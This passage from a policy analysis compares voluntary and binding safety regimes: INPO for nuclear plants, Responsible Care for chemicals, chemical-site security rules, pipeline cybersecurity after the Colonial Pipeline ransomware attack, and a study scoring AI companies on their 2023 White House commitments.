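INPO argues that it can do this work only in private. Its officials told GAO that if the public could read the reports, plant staff would be less candid with evaluators and companies would defend themselves instead of trying to improve. A federal court accepted a version of this argument in March 1990, when it let the NRC withhold INPO's accounts of mishaps from a group that had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. An appeals court agreed in 1992.

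The NRC was issuing about 90 public notices a year about possible safety problems. In about 12 cases over two years, it had decided against a notice because INPO had already told the industry. GAO was worried that the public, including people living near the plants, did not get these warnings. It recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had covered the same problems.

A second risk was that the NRC would do less because INPO was doing more. In 1991 GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But in 1982 the NRC had cut its team reviews of plant management from ten a year to between three and six, because INPO was doing something similar. A few years later, equipment failures and operator errors caused the Davis-Besse plant to lose its feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor. One of the NRC's management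 reviews had missed the danger the year before. The agency replaced these reviews with inspections of the equipment.

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors improved. A typical reactor had around seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. These shutdowns put extreme stress on equipment, which raises the risk of a serious accident. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, found that the risk of unplanned outages, most of which start with such a shutdown, fell after Three Mile Island. Reactors also ran for more of the time. They produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980, and NEI (2000), the industry's lobbying body, put the 1999 figure at about 86%. This measures reliability rather than safety, though plants that keep breaking down are rarely safe.

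It is much harder to say how much of this was INPO's doing. The NRC tightened its own rules sharply after the accident. State regulators, who set electricity prices, became less willing to let utilities pass the cost of mistakes on to customers. Operators were also gaining experience with machines that had been fairly new in 1979. These changes all happened in the same years, and because every operator joined INPO, there are no non-members for comparison.

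Another explanation is the profit motive. From the late 1990s about half of the country's reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent companies that sold power on the open market. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would skimp on safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the sold reactors with changes at the others over the same period, and found that safety improved after the sales.

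A hypothetical 1,000-megawatt reactor illustrates Hausman's reasoning. Selling power at $30 a megawatt-hour, it earns $720,000 a day. An independent owner loses all of that when the reactor shuts down unexpectedly, while a regulated utility may be able to pass some of the loss on to its customers.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Hausman's own summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), claims only that safety did not get worse and may have improved. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in data and method and found a much smaller and less significant effect. The sales also came too late to explain the improvement of the 1980s and most of the 1990s. The research does show that profit-seeking owners could run reactors at least as safely as regulated utilities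 in an industry monitored by both INPO and the NRC.

Both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations could miss serious problems. In 2002 a workman at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a large rust hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The lid had been corroding for years, during which inspectors from both organisations had visited the plant. Victor Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner, called the incident the country's closest brush with disaster since Three Mile Island.

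INPO now faces a change in its membership. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an American Nuclear Society interview, covers INPO's plans to help newcomers who are designing and building reactors. INPO developed among a small group of established utilities whose chief executives met every year, and start-ups may be harder to embarrass.

### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Public opinion in the United States had already turned against the chemical industry, and according to King and Lenox the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careless companies damaged the reputation of careful ones.

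The industry's trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to sign up. It had ten principles and six codes, which covered matters such as process safety, pollution and emergency plans and included more than 100 management practices.

The codes set out what companies should do but included no pollution targets. The pollution code, for example, asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. As King and Lenox point out, a company could meet it by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet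 glove, but no iron fist", could expel a persistent offender but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

### Measuring the promise

King and Lenox could test the programme because federal law required factories to report their toxic chemical releases whether or not they were members. They followed 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical according to the smallest spill that the government treats as an emergency. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from a facility of a given size and industry, and scored each facility by how far it was above or below that estimate.

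Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. That could be good, because these firms have the most to learn, or bad, because they have the most to hide. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members began improving faster, while members continued at about their old pace.

King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm. The gap was no longer statistically significant when they used a stricter method that allows for permanent differences between firms. However, that method relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier.

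In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought even this was hard to conclude from the earlier data. Factories reported changes in their output inconsistently, so a plant whose production had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. The bigger problem was that firms choose whether to join, and whatever leads them to join may also affect how much they pollute.

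The study relied on pressures that push a firm to join without changing what happens at the plant being studied. If regulators force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less because it has already done some of the work. All of Dow's plants then become members, including one in Louisiana, where the New Jersey regulators have no power. If membership reduces pollution, it should do so in Louisiana too. Dow might apply lessons from New Jersey in Louisiana without the programme's help, but this would tend to bias the results in the programme's favour.

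Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's result was worse for the programme than King and Lenox's. In the version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of progress.

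The exact figure is uncertain. An earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, found an increase of only 7% to 9% in air pollution relative to plant size, and only in some versions of the calculation. In that draft's raw numbers, members' air pollution on this measure fell by 11.8% a year in the 1990s, against 2.6% for non-members, so the result depends on the correction for who joined. Still, the two pairs of researchers used different methods, and neither found that the programme reduced the average member's pollution.

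The findings on accidents are different. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used a similar approach on nearly 3,000 plants and found that membership reduced accidents by about three a year for every 100 plants, or 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15% on the same baseline. The true effect could be anywhere from modest to very large, but both methods suggest that membership reduces accidents.

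The same programme, in the same years, seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. A likely reason is that an explosion kills a company's own workers and wrecks its own equipment, while a steady leak of solvent into the air mostly harms the neighbours. Companies therefore have reason to follow other members' advice on preventing explosions even if nobody checks, but following advice on solvent leaks costs them money and brings them little in return.

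There is also evidence that the programme protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King (2008) found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the damage from one chemical firm's accident spread further to other chemical firms after a major industry crisis, and less far once Responsible Care existed. King and Lenox had suspected something like this. A trade association can protect members that pollute by improving public opinion of the industry, whereas fishermen who overfish lose the fish. Michael Givel, a political scientist cited by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, reviewed formerly confidential association documents and concluded that the programme was a publicity effort to hold off regulation.

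### Bringing in auditors

The association changed the programme in the early 2000s. From 2005 every member needed a certificate from an outside auditor for its headquarters and its facilities (Quality Digest, 2006). Companies could choose between two standards for managing health, safety and the environment, and they had to report performance data, which the association posted online. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business article by Andrew King, says his study with Lenox contributed directly to the reform.

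Critics had asked for outside checking, but it does not seem to have worked. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members and non-members among 821 plants before and after the change, from 1996 to 2010, and found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. A small effect could have gone undetected, particularly on accidents, which are rare, but a large improvement would probably have shown up.

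The auditors checked whether a company had a proper management system. A plant can have written procedures, trained staff and a file of completed corrective actions and still release as much pollution as it did the year before.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits. It also reports that since 2017 members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% and sulphur oxide emissions relative to output by 39%. The 6% cut, spread over roughly eight years, is less than 1% a year. Without figures for non-members, nobody can tell how much of either cut the programme achieved.

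### Why the results differ

The two schemes give different answers to almost every question about how a promise works:

| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 | Responsible Care since 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What members promise** | To meet objectives stricter than the law | To follow management practices, with no set level of pollution | To run a certified management system and report data |
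| **Can an outsider check?** | The NRC and NEIL can read the reports; the public cannot | Only through federal emissions data | Auditors can check the system; some data is public |
| **Who checks** | INPO's own teams | Each company | Auditors from outside the industry |
| **What follows a breach** | Embarrassment before other chief executives, higher premiums, possibly an NRC shutdown | Offers of help; no expulsions by 2000 | Loss of the certificate, and possibly of membership |
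| **Who can leave** | In practice nobody, without risking insurance | Any firm willing to leave the association | The same |

The most important difference is probably the NRC. King and Lenox borrow Rees's phrase "regulatory gorilla in the closet" for an agency that could punish a company if persuasion failed. They suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from people outside the industry who know what is going on inside the firm. Chemical companies had regulators too, but Responsible Care had no process for reporting a member's bad results to them.

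The later research fits this theory fairly well. Certification brought in outsiders, perhaps informed ones, but the worst they could do was withhold a certificate. If checking alone were enough, the change in 2005 should have made more difference. The theory doesn't easily explain why accidents fell before 2005, when there were no penalties, unless companies were mainly protecting themselves.

Other differences favoured the nuclear scheme. INPO dealt with fewer companies. In its early decades they hardly competed, because each utility sold power in its own territory at a regulated price. This let them share what they knew. Reactor owners also depended on one another more than chemical firms did. Most chemical firms survived other firms' disasters, but reactor owners had good reason to think they might not survive an accident at another company's plant.

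Two industries are too few to show how much each of these contributed. The evidence on Responsible Care is also stronger than the evidence on INPO. Several teams of economists have studied Responsible Care using data from thousands of plants, including plants outside it, and their findings on pollution are about as solid as such research gets. The case for INPO rests on Rees's interviews, a strong trend with several possible causes, and the judgement of people who worked with it. It is persuasive, but nobody has been able to test it in the same way, partly because every operator joined, leaving no outside plants for comparison, and partly because the ratings are secret.

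People who have tried to copy INPO have generally wanted to copy the regulator too. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, Bill Reilly, co-chairman of the White House commission on the disaster, said the commission might propose a similar body for offshore drilling. He wanted it in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

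### Chemical sites without a security rule

The chemical industry has also moved in the opposite direction, from a binding rule to a voluntary one. Ordinary safety law deals with accidents and does little to prevent deliberate attacks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress therefore authorised the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which took effect in 2007. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, later ran them.

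HS Today's *CFATS Expiration* gives CISA's account of how the standards worked. Officials screened more than 40,000 facilities and classed about 3,200 as high-risk. Each of these had to write and carry out a security plan. CISA made about 160 inspections a month and found gaps in more than a third. It also checked anyone with access to the most dangerous chemicals against the government's terrorist watchlist, about 300 new names a day.

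The legal authority for the programme ran out on 28 July 2023. Three days earlier, the House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, according to 3E, a company that sells chemical safety services. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked the extension in the Senate. He objected that nobody had properly reviewed what the programme cost and whether it worked, Florida Politics (2024) reported.

Paul's criticism of the evidence was reasonable. Most of the figures supporting the programme come from the agency that ran it, including an estimate that security at high-risk sites had improved by nearly 60%. Terrorist attacks on American chemical plants are so rare that counting them would not show whether the standards prevented any. But inspections were regularly finding gaps, which is a reason to keep the programme running while it is reviewed.

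The American Chemistry Council, the association behind Responsible Care, wanted the binding rules back. Its spokesman told 3E that the standards set goals and let each company decide how to meet them. The association also had little to lose by supporting a law, since it would apply to competitors outside its membership too. Even if all of the association's roughly 1,200 audited facilities were high-risk, they would make up only about 40% of the high-risk sites.

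CISA now offers advice and assessments to any facility that asks, through a voluntary programme called ChemLock. About 100 inspectors moved to it when the standards lapsed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* (2023). CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* says the agency can no longer require a company to report its chemicals, let inspectors in or follow the security plan it has already written. Companies have made no commitment to use ChemLock.

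If CISA had kept up its old pace, it would have carried out around 6,400 more inspections by the end of November 2026 and found something to fix in more than 2,000 of them. Some companies will have found and fixed the same gaps themselves, but nobody knows how many because the government no longer collects the information.

Companies cannot replace federal vetting on their own because the government controls the watchlist. CISA estimated that about 41,000 people gained access to dangerous chemicals without a check in roughly the first four months after federal vetting stopped. In September 2026, GAO's *Chemical Security* reported that 89 million people lived or worked near a high-risk site in 2025, and urged the department to offer companies voluntary vetting of their staff.

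The standards themselves are still not in force. CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* (2026) attributes this largely to one senator's objection. MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts* (2026) reported in November that CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, and that the administration's 2027 budget would cut about 867 more positions.

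## Pipeline cybersecurity: from voluntary guidelines to orders

In 2021, two years before the chemical standards lapsed, the Department of Homeland Security began ordering pipeline companies to protect themselves, after almost two decades of asking them to do so voluntarily. The orders started within three weeks of an attack in which criminals locked the computer files of a company that carries nearly half of the East Coast's fuel.

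In 2001, Congress put the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for screening airline passengers, in charge of security for all transport. That includes more than 2.7 million miles of pipeline run by over 3,000 companies. TSA concentrated on the 100 systems that carry the most oil and gas.

### Guidelines and invitations

TSA published its Pipeline Security Guidelines in 2011. An operator that follows them writes a security plan, lists its critical facilities, checks those facilities for weaknesses at least every three years, and protects the computers that run its valves and pumps. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018), members of two natural gas associations had voluntarily committed to follow the guidelines.

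TSA staff would visit a company's head office to compare its policies with the guidelines, or inspect a site, but the company could decline either visit. TSA made no detailed cybersecurity assessment of any pipeline until December 2018, when it began offering a review that examines the design of a company's network and samples its traffic. Companies faced no penalty for ignoring the guidelines, according to Stars and Stripes' *Colonial hack exposed government's light-touch oversight of pipeline cybersecurity* (2021).

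A 2007 law allowed the department to make its recommendations binding. In theory, the threat of a rule can keep companies following voluntary guidelines, but after more than a decade the department had never used this power, so pipeline companies had little reason to fear it.

### What the auditors found

GAO's audit, published that December, found that TSA had too few people to do the checking. Its pipeline branch had 13 staff in fiscal 2010 and 2011, 14 in 2012 and 2013, one in 2014, and six from 2015 to 2018. TSA made no head-office reviews in 2014. Covering the top 100 systems took 46 reviews, since some companies own several systems, and TSA aimed to review each company every two or three years. It did 23 reviews in the first ten months of fiscal 2018, enough to meet that target.

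TSA's site inspections covered only the facilities that operators themselves had listed as critical, and the operators of at least 34 of the top 100 systems had listed none. Three of the ten operators that GAO interviewed said some companies might be taking advantage of vague definitions. TSA officials replied that they had questioned these companies closely, and that the systems had enough spare capacity to keep running without any one facility. That is plausible for a company with parallel lines, but TSA's definition of a critical facility also covered places where an attack could cause mass casualties, which spare capacity does not prevent.

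TSA also could not tell whether its visits helped, because for five years it had not recorded whether companies acted on its recommendations. It had last ranked pipeline systems by risk in 2014, using a method that did not specifically account for cyberattacks. Six of the ten operators thought TSA's level of cyber expertise might limit its ability to review them.

The department accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations but called the phrase "significant weaknesses" an "unfortunate mischaracterization", according to E&E News' *TSA's oversight isn't ensuring pipeline security, GAO reports*. TSA then expanded its pipeline staff from six positions to 34. By 12 May 2021, five days into the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, it had closed seven of the recommendations but still had no plan for the staff and skills it needed, S&P Global (2021) reported.

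### The attack on Colonial

Colonial's 5,500 miles of pipeline carry more than 100 million gallons of petrol, diesel and jet fuel a day. On 29 April 2021 an intruder logged in to the company's network with an employee's username and password. Mandiant, a security firm Colonial hired, investigated the break-in, and Carmakal (2021) gave Congress its findings in *Prepared Statement*. The intruder had used an old profile on Colonial's virtual private network, which lets staff work remotely, and the profile did not require a one-time code.

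Colonial normally required a second form of identification. In testimony published in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), its chief executive, Joseph Blount, said that the company had not meant the old profile to be in use and that hired testers had not found it. He also said that the password was complicated and that investigators did not yet know how the attackers had obtained it.

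The attackers, a criminal group called DarkSide, copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours and encrypted Colonial's office systems. On 7 May a ransom demand appeared in a control room, and the supervisor there ordered the pipeline to shut down. That morning, and probably for days afterwards, Colonial could not rule out that DarkSide had also reached the computers that control the pipeline. It could not rule out a physical attack either, so staff drove some 29,000 miles along the route looking for damage. A month later Mandiant still had no evidence that DarkSide had reached the control computers.

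Colonial restarted the pipeline on Wednesday 12 May. It had completely shut down the pipeline only once before, for a couple of hours at the turn of the millennium, amid concern about the Y2K computer bug. Drivers bought fuel in a panic and many filling stations ran dry. Blount described people filling rubbish bags with petrol and fighting in queues. Federal officials let lorry drivers work longer hours and carry heavier loads of fuel.

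Blount decided on the first evening to negotiate, and the company paid 75 bitcoins, worth about $4.4 million, the next day. The FBI advises against paying because ransoms encourage more attacks and do not guarantee that the victim gets its data back. But Blount did not yet know how much of the network the attackers had damaged or whether the backups were sound, and the ransom was about four cents for each gallon the pipeline moves in a day. The backups turned out to be sound. The attackers' decryption tool worked "to some degree", and in June Colonial was still restoring seven finance systems. The Justice Department recovered 63.7 of the bitcoins.

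Colonial did better at warning others. It called the FBI within hours, and the FBI brought in CISA. Colonial gave them technical traces of the attack, and the two agencies published advice for other companies within four days. Colonial turned down CISA's offer to help on its network because it was already working with Mandiant. CISA's acting director told senators he doubted that Colonial would have contacted his agency if the FBI had not done so. Blount said he was disappointed by that, since the company had known from its first call that CISA would be joining.

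### The review that kept slipping

Bonnie Watson Coleman, the chairwoman of a House subcommittee, said TSA had asked Colonial at least 13 times before the attack to take part in physical and cybersecurity reviews. Colonial had repeatedly postponed the reviews, citing COVID-19, and had left some of TSA's emails unanswered. It agreed to the cybersecurity review three weeks after the ransom demand. Her statement is in the record of a June hearing, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Cyber Threats in the Pipeline* (2021).

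Blount denied that the company had been avoiding TSA and blamed the pandemic and an office move, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Sonya Proctor, the TSA official in charge of pipelines, was less critical than Watson Coleman. She said TSA and Colonial had been talking "over a period of time" and that a review was now due in the last week of July. TSA had reviewed Colonial's head office and sites in earlier years. The company also told E&E News (*Colonial touts cyber 'best practices.' It was still hacked*) that TSA interviewed it every year and that these interviews had covered its cyber defences.

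Both sides agree that the detailed review had not happened, so the dispute is mostly about motive. GAO noted in 2018 that, according to TSA, no operator had ever declined a review, but a company could repeatedly postpone one without declining it.

### The orders

TSA's first binding directive took effect on 28 May 2021. Operators of critical pipelines had to report cyber incidents to CISA, name a coordinator officials could reach at any hour, compare their defences with the old guidelines, and send TSA a list of gaps with a plan for closing them. Blount said Colonial already complied. He told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that regulation "can be healthy" and that standards would particularly help smaller, less sophisticated companies.

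The second directive, in July, was much less popular. It required operators to install specific protections by set dates, with deadlines for software updates and password changes. TSA kept the text secret at first so that attackers could not study it. Companies that left problems uncorrected would face fines, as Claims Journal's *U.S. to Boost Pipeline Cyber Protections in Wake of Colonial Hack* (2021) had predicted.

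Trade associations complained that TSA had given them little time to comment and that many of the measures suited office computers better than pipeline equipment. An office can restart a laptop to install an update, but a pump controller may run for years without a break, and a faulty update can stop the flow or create a safety hazard. Operators sent TSA hundreds of requests to use other measures. Several Republican senators asked the department's inspector general to look into how TSA had written the rules.

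In July 2022, TSA relented and revised its directive to set outcomes and let each operator propose how to reach them. An operator must separate its office network from its control systems so that either can keep working if attackers get into the other. It must also control who has access, watch for intruders and fix known software flaws according to risk. TSA approves the operator's plan, and the operator tests its defences every year. The agency had already extended the deadline for reporting an incident from 12 hours to 24.

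| | Before May 2021 | Since July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| **What operators agree or have to do** | Follow the guidelines they judge applicable | Reach set outcomes through a plan that TSA approves |
| **Can an outsider check?** | Only if the operator accepts a visit | TSA can; the public cannot see the plans |
| **Who checks** | TSA, with six pipeline staff in 2018 | The operator every year, and TSA's inspectors |
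| **What follows a breach** | Nothing | Possible fines |
| **Who can leave** | Any operator, at any time | No operator that TSA has designated as critical |

INPO treats nuclear plants in much the same way. The approach relies heavily on TSA's judgement, because judging whether a company's network design is good enough takes much more expertise than checking whether a software update arrived on time.

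These directives are emergency measures, and TSA has to keep renewing them. In November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule that would turn their main requirements into regulation for just under 300 companies in pipelines, railways and other surface transport. It took comments until February 2025. A separate reporting rule for all critical infrastructure is further along. Under a 2022 law, companies will have to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) says the final version went to the White House for review by 1 October 2026 and will probably take effect in early 2027.

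There is little public evidence on whether pipelines have become safer, partly because the plans and inspection results are confidential. In September 2023 the department's inspector general urged TSA to better track whether operators had done what the 2021 directives required. GAO had made almost the same complaint about the voluntary reviews five years earlier.

### Would a rule have stopped it?

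Watson Coleman concluded that "voluntary standards have proven insufficient," but a binding rule might not have prevented the Colonial attack. The attackers got in through one forgotten account that did not require a second form of identification. Colonial already required one elsewhere, so if a rule had demanded it everywhere, the company would probably have reported in good faith that it complied. Its own testers had missed the account, and a government inspector might well have missed it too. Federal agencies, which must follow binding security orders, had suffered serious break-ins only months before.

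Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin went further, doubting that the government could keep its standards up to date and disliking the idea of fining the victims of a crime. He proposed private certification modeled on ISO, the international standards body, with insurers charging less to companies that scored well. Although the nuclear industry's experience with insurers is encouraging for this proposal, the chemical industry's experience with outside auditors gives some reason to doubt it.

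The attackers got in through a forgotten account, but the fuel shortages came from the shutdown. Colonial closed the whole pipeline because it did not know whether an intruder in its office network could reach its pumps. A company that had separated its office network from its pump controls, and had tested the separation, would have had a better chance of keeping the fuel moving. The pipeline was running again weeks before the last finance systems were restored, so it could evidently run without some of the office network. A cautious supervisor might still have stopped the flow that morning, but perhaps for a few hours instead of five days.

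A rule also makes companies count losses that fall on other people. Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire asked Blount whether Colonial had ever considered the effect of a cyberattack on consumers or the economy when deciding how much to spend on security. "I would not say that we approached it that way," he replied. This is the reluctance that Carr found among infrastructure owners, though Blount added that the board had never refused money for safety or security. Colonial's managers knew that the country depended on them but had no procedure for estimating what an attack would cost the public.

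The voluntary scheme failed to get a detailed cybersecurity review done at the country's most important fuel pipeline. It was also badly understaffed, so it is hard to say how much of the failure was due to its being voluntary. A binding rule might not have done much better with six people enforcing it.

Colonial was already subject to binding Department of Transportation pipeline safety rules, which cover how control rooms prepare to run a pipeline by hand. The department's inspectors examined Colonial's control rooms in 2020. In May 2022, a year after the attack, the department proposed a penalty of nearly $1 million, alleging that poor preparation for a manual shutdown and restart had made the shortages worse. Colonial contested the case. At a hearing described in E&E News' *Colonial fights charges of 'ad hoc' response to pipeline hack*, its lawyer called the suggestion that the company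 had been unprepared "inappropriate and incorrect". If the regulators are right, the penalty came too late to improve Colonial's preparation, even though the inspections took place before the attack.

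## The 2023 White House commitments on AI

The White House announced its first set of safety commitments from AI companies on 21 July 2023. Nobody in the US government had the job of inspecting those companies, whereas TSA had inspectors who could ask to visit pipeline companies, even if the companies could postpone. The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

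### The eight commitments

The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, is only a few pages long. The companies promised to:

1. test their models, using their own staff and outside experts, for dangers such as help with weapons, help with cyberattacks, the ability to copy themselves, and bias;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments, through a forum that they would set up or join;
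3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from their own staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. mark AI-generated audio and images so that users can recognise them;
6. publish what each new model can do, where it falls short, and what people should and should not use it for;
7. put a priority on research into risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy;
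8. use frontier AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of the commitments are much easier to check than others. Anyone can find out whether a company pays people to report flaws in its models, but it is hard to imagine what evidence would show whether a company was "empowering trust and safety teams", which is part of the seventh commitment.

The third commitment is more specific. A company must limit access to the weights to staff whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store the weights somewhere "appropriately secure". The standard is the protection the company already gives its most valuable trade secrets. That protection reflects the harm a theft would do to the company but, like Colonial's security budget, not the harm it would do to other people.

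The fifth commitment, on marking AI-generated content, does not cover text. The announcement referred to AI-generated content in general, but Ee and O'Brien noted that the detailed wording covered only audio and visual content, so AI-written disinformation would fall outside it. They could not tell whether the gap was due to politics or to the technical difficulty of marking text.

### Which models, and for how long

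Five of the eight commitments apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". These cover testing, protecting model weights, rewards for finding flaws, marking AI-generated content, and public reports. The text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so every model then on the market was exempt. For example, OpenAI could have kept these commitments without publishing a report on GPT-4 or paying anyone to find flaws in it.

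It isn't clear whether "current" means July 2023 or the day a company releases its model. Suppose one company releases a model stronger than GPT-4 in March, and in June a rival releases one that is slightly weaker but still stronger than GPT-4. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover both models. If it means the release date, they cover only the first, although the second may be nearly as dangerous.

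When the second group joined in September, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best one. This made more sense for firms well behind the leaders, which might otherwise have made five promises about models they would never build. A company could still release a smaller model without testing it.

The companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. Relying on voluntary commitments until then is sensible on paper, but the text has no end date, review or procedure for leaving. It also does not specify whether a state law would count or how many of the eight subjects a law must cover. Ee and O'Brien wondered whether the commitments would become a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it.

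### The word "duty"

The White House wrote in its preface to the list that AI companies have "a profound obligation" to behave responsibly. It said they also have duties to make sure their products are safe before release, to put security first, and to do right by the public.

In the list of commitments, the companies "commit", "recognize", "acknowledge" and "intend", and the words "duty" and "obligation" do not appear. The government said the companies had a moral duty, but they promised certain conduct without agreeing that they owed it to anyone.

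The list is also less demanding than the preface. The preface calls for products to be safe, while the list calls for them to be tested. The preface says companies should ensure their technology does not promote bias, but the list has them prioritise research on avoiding it. The preface also says companies should publish their safety assessments, but the sixth commitment lets them withhold results on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose. That exception is reasonable, but the other differences are harder to justify. They mean that a critic who reads the preface and a company lawyer who reads the list can reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

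In the preface, officials described the list as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

### Scoring the companies

The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments. The most thorough check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by four university researchers (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). They used the text's own words to turn the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, between two and seven for each commitment, and scored each of the 16 companies on all 30. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Press reports and leaks did not count.

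Two of the researchers scored every pair separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. The whole team settled the disagreements. The paper calls this level of agreement substantial, but two people who each gave points at random to half the pairs would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is roughly midway between guesswork and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments and the uneven detail in companies' documents. With this much room for disagreement, a company can easily persuade itself that it has complied.

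The average company scored 52%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, did worst with 13%. (The conference version gives a slightly higher average, 53.3%, in its results.)

OpenAI's score shows how the rubric works. It earned 25 of the 30 points:

| Commitment | OpenAI's points | Why it lost points | Average of the 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
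| Testing | 3 of 3 | | 35% |
| Sharing information | 4 of 4 | | 53% |
| Protecting weights | 2 of 3 | No evidence of an insider-threat programme | 23% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 of 2 | | 34% |
| Marking AI content | 4 of 4 | | 92% |
| Public reports | 5 of 7 | No full account of the model's limitations; no list of suitable uses | 64% |
| Research on social risks | 3 of 4 | No evidence of an empowered trust and safety team | 55% |
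| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | No qualifying programme to help citizens understand AI | 35% |

For protecting model weights, the researchers gave OpenAI one point for building secure research environments and another for AccessManager, an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive material. They didn't give it the third point because they found nothing about insider threats. For testing, OpenAI earned all three points because the safety report on its o1 model covered every danger in the commitment and the company had set up a network of outside testers.

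All 30 points count equally, which produces some odd results. OpenAI lost as much for failing to list the suitable uses of its model as for showing no sign of a programme to catch thieves on its staff. Protecting weights is worth three points, one fewer than marking audio and images, so a company that left its weights completely unprotected could still score 90%.

The high average score for marking AI content is also partly misleading, because the researchers gave full marks by default to the many companies that did not make audio or images.

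Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero. The table's 23%, with ten companies at zero, comes from a later scoring in which Palantir received all three points by default because the researchers did not consider it a developer of frontier models. The 17% is the better guide, since Palantir had shown nothing about protecting weights. Apart from Palantir, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two of the three points, and only Anthropic disclosed an insider-threat programme.

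### Early signers and late ones

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. They suspect the promises suited the first group's businesses better.

Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, fits the scores more closely. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it five days after the July announcement, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies have the six highest scores, averaging 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies. Inflection signed in July 2023 but never joined the Forum, and it scored 37%, like many of the later signers. Forum membership was enough to earn points on two indicators, but this explains at most 6.7 points of the 33.7-point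 gap.

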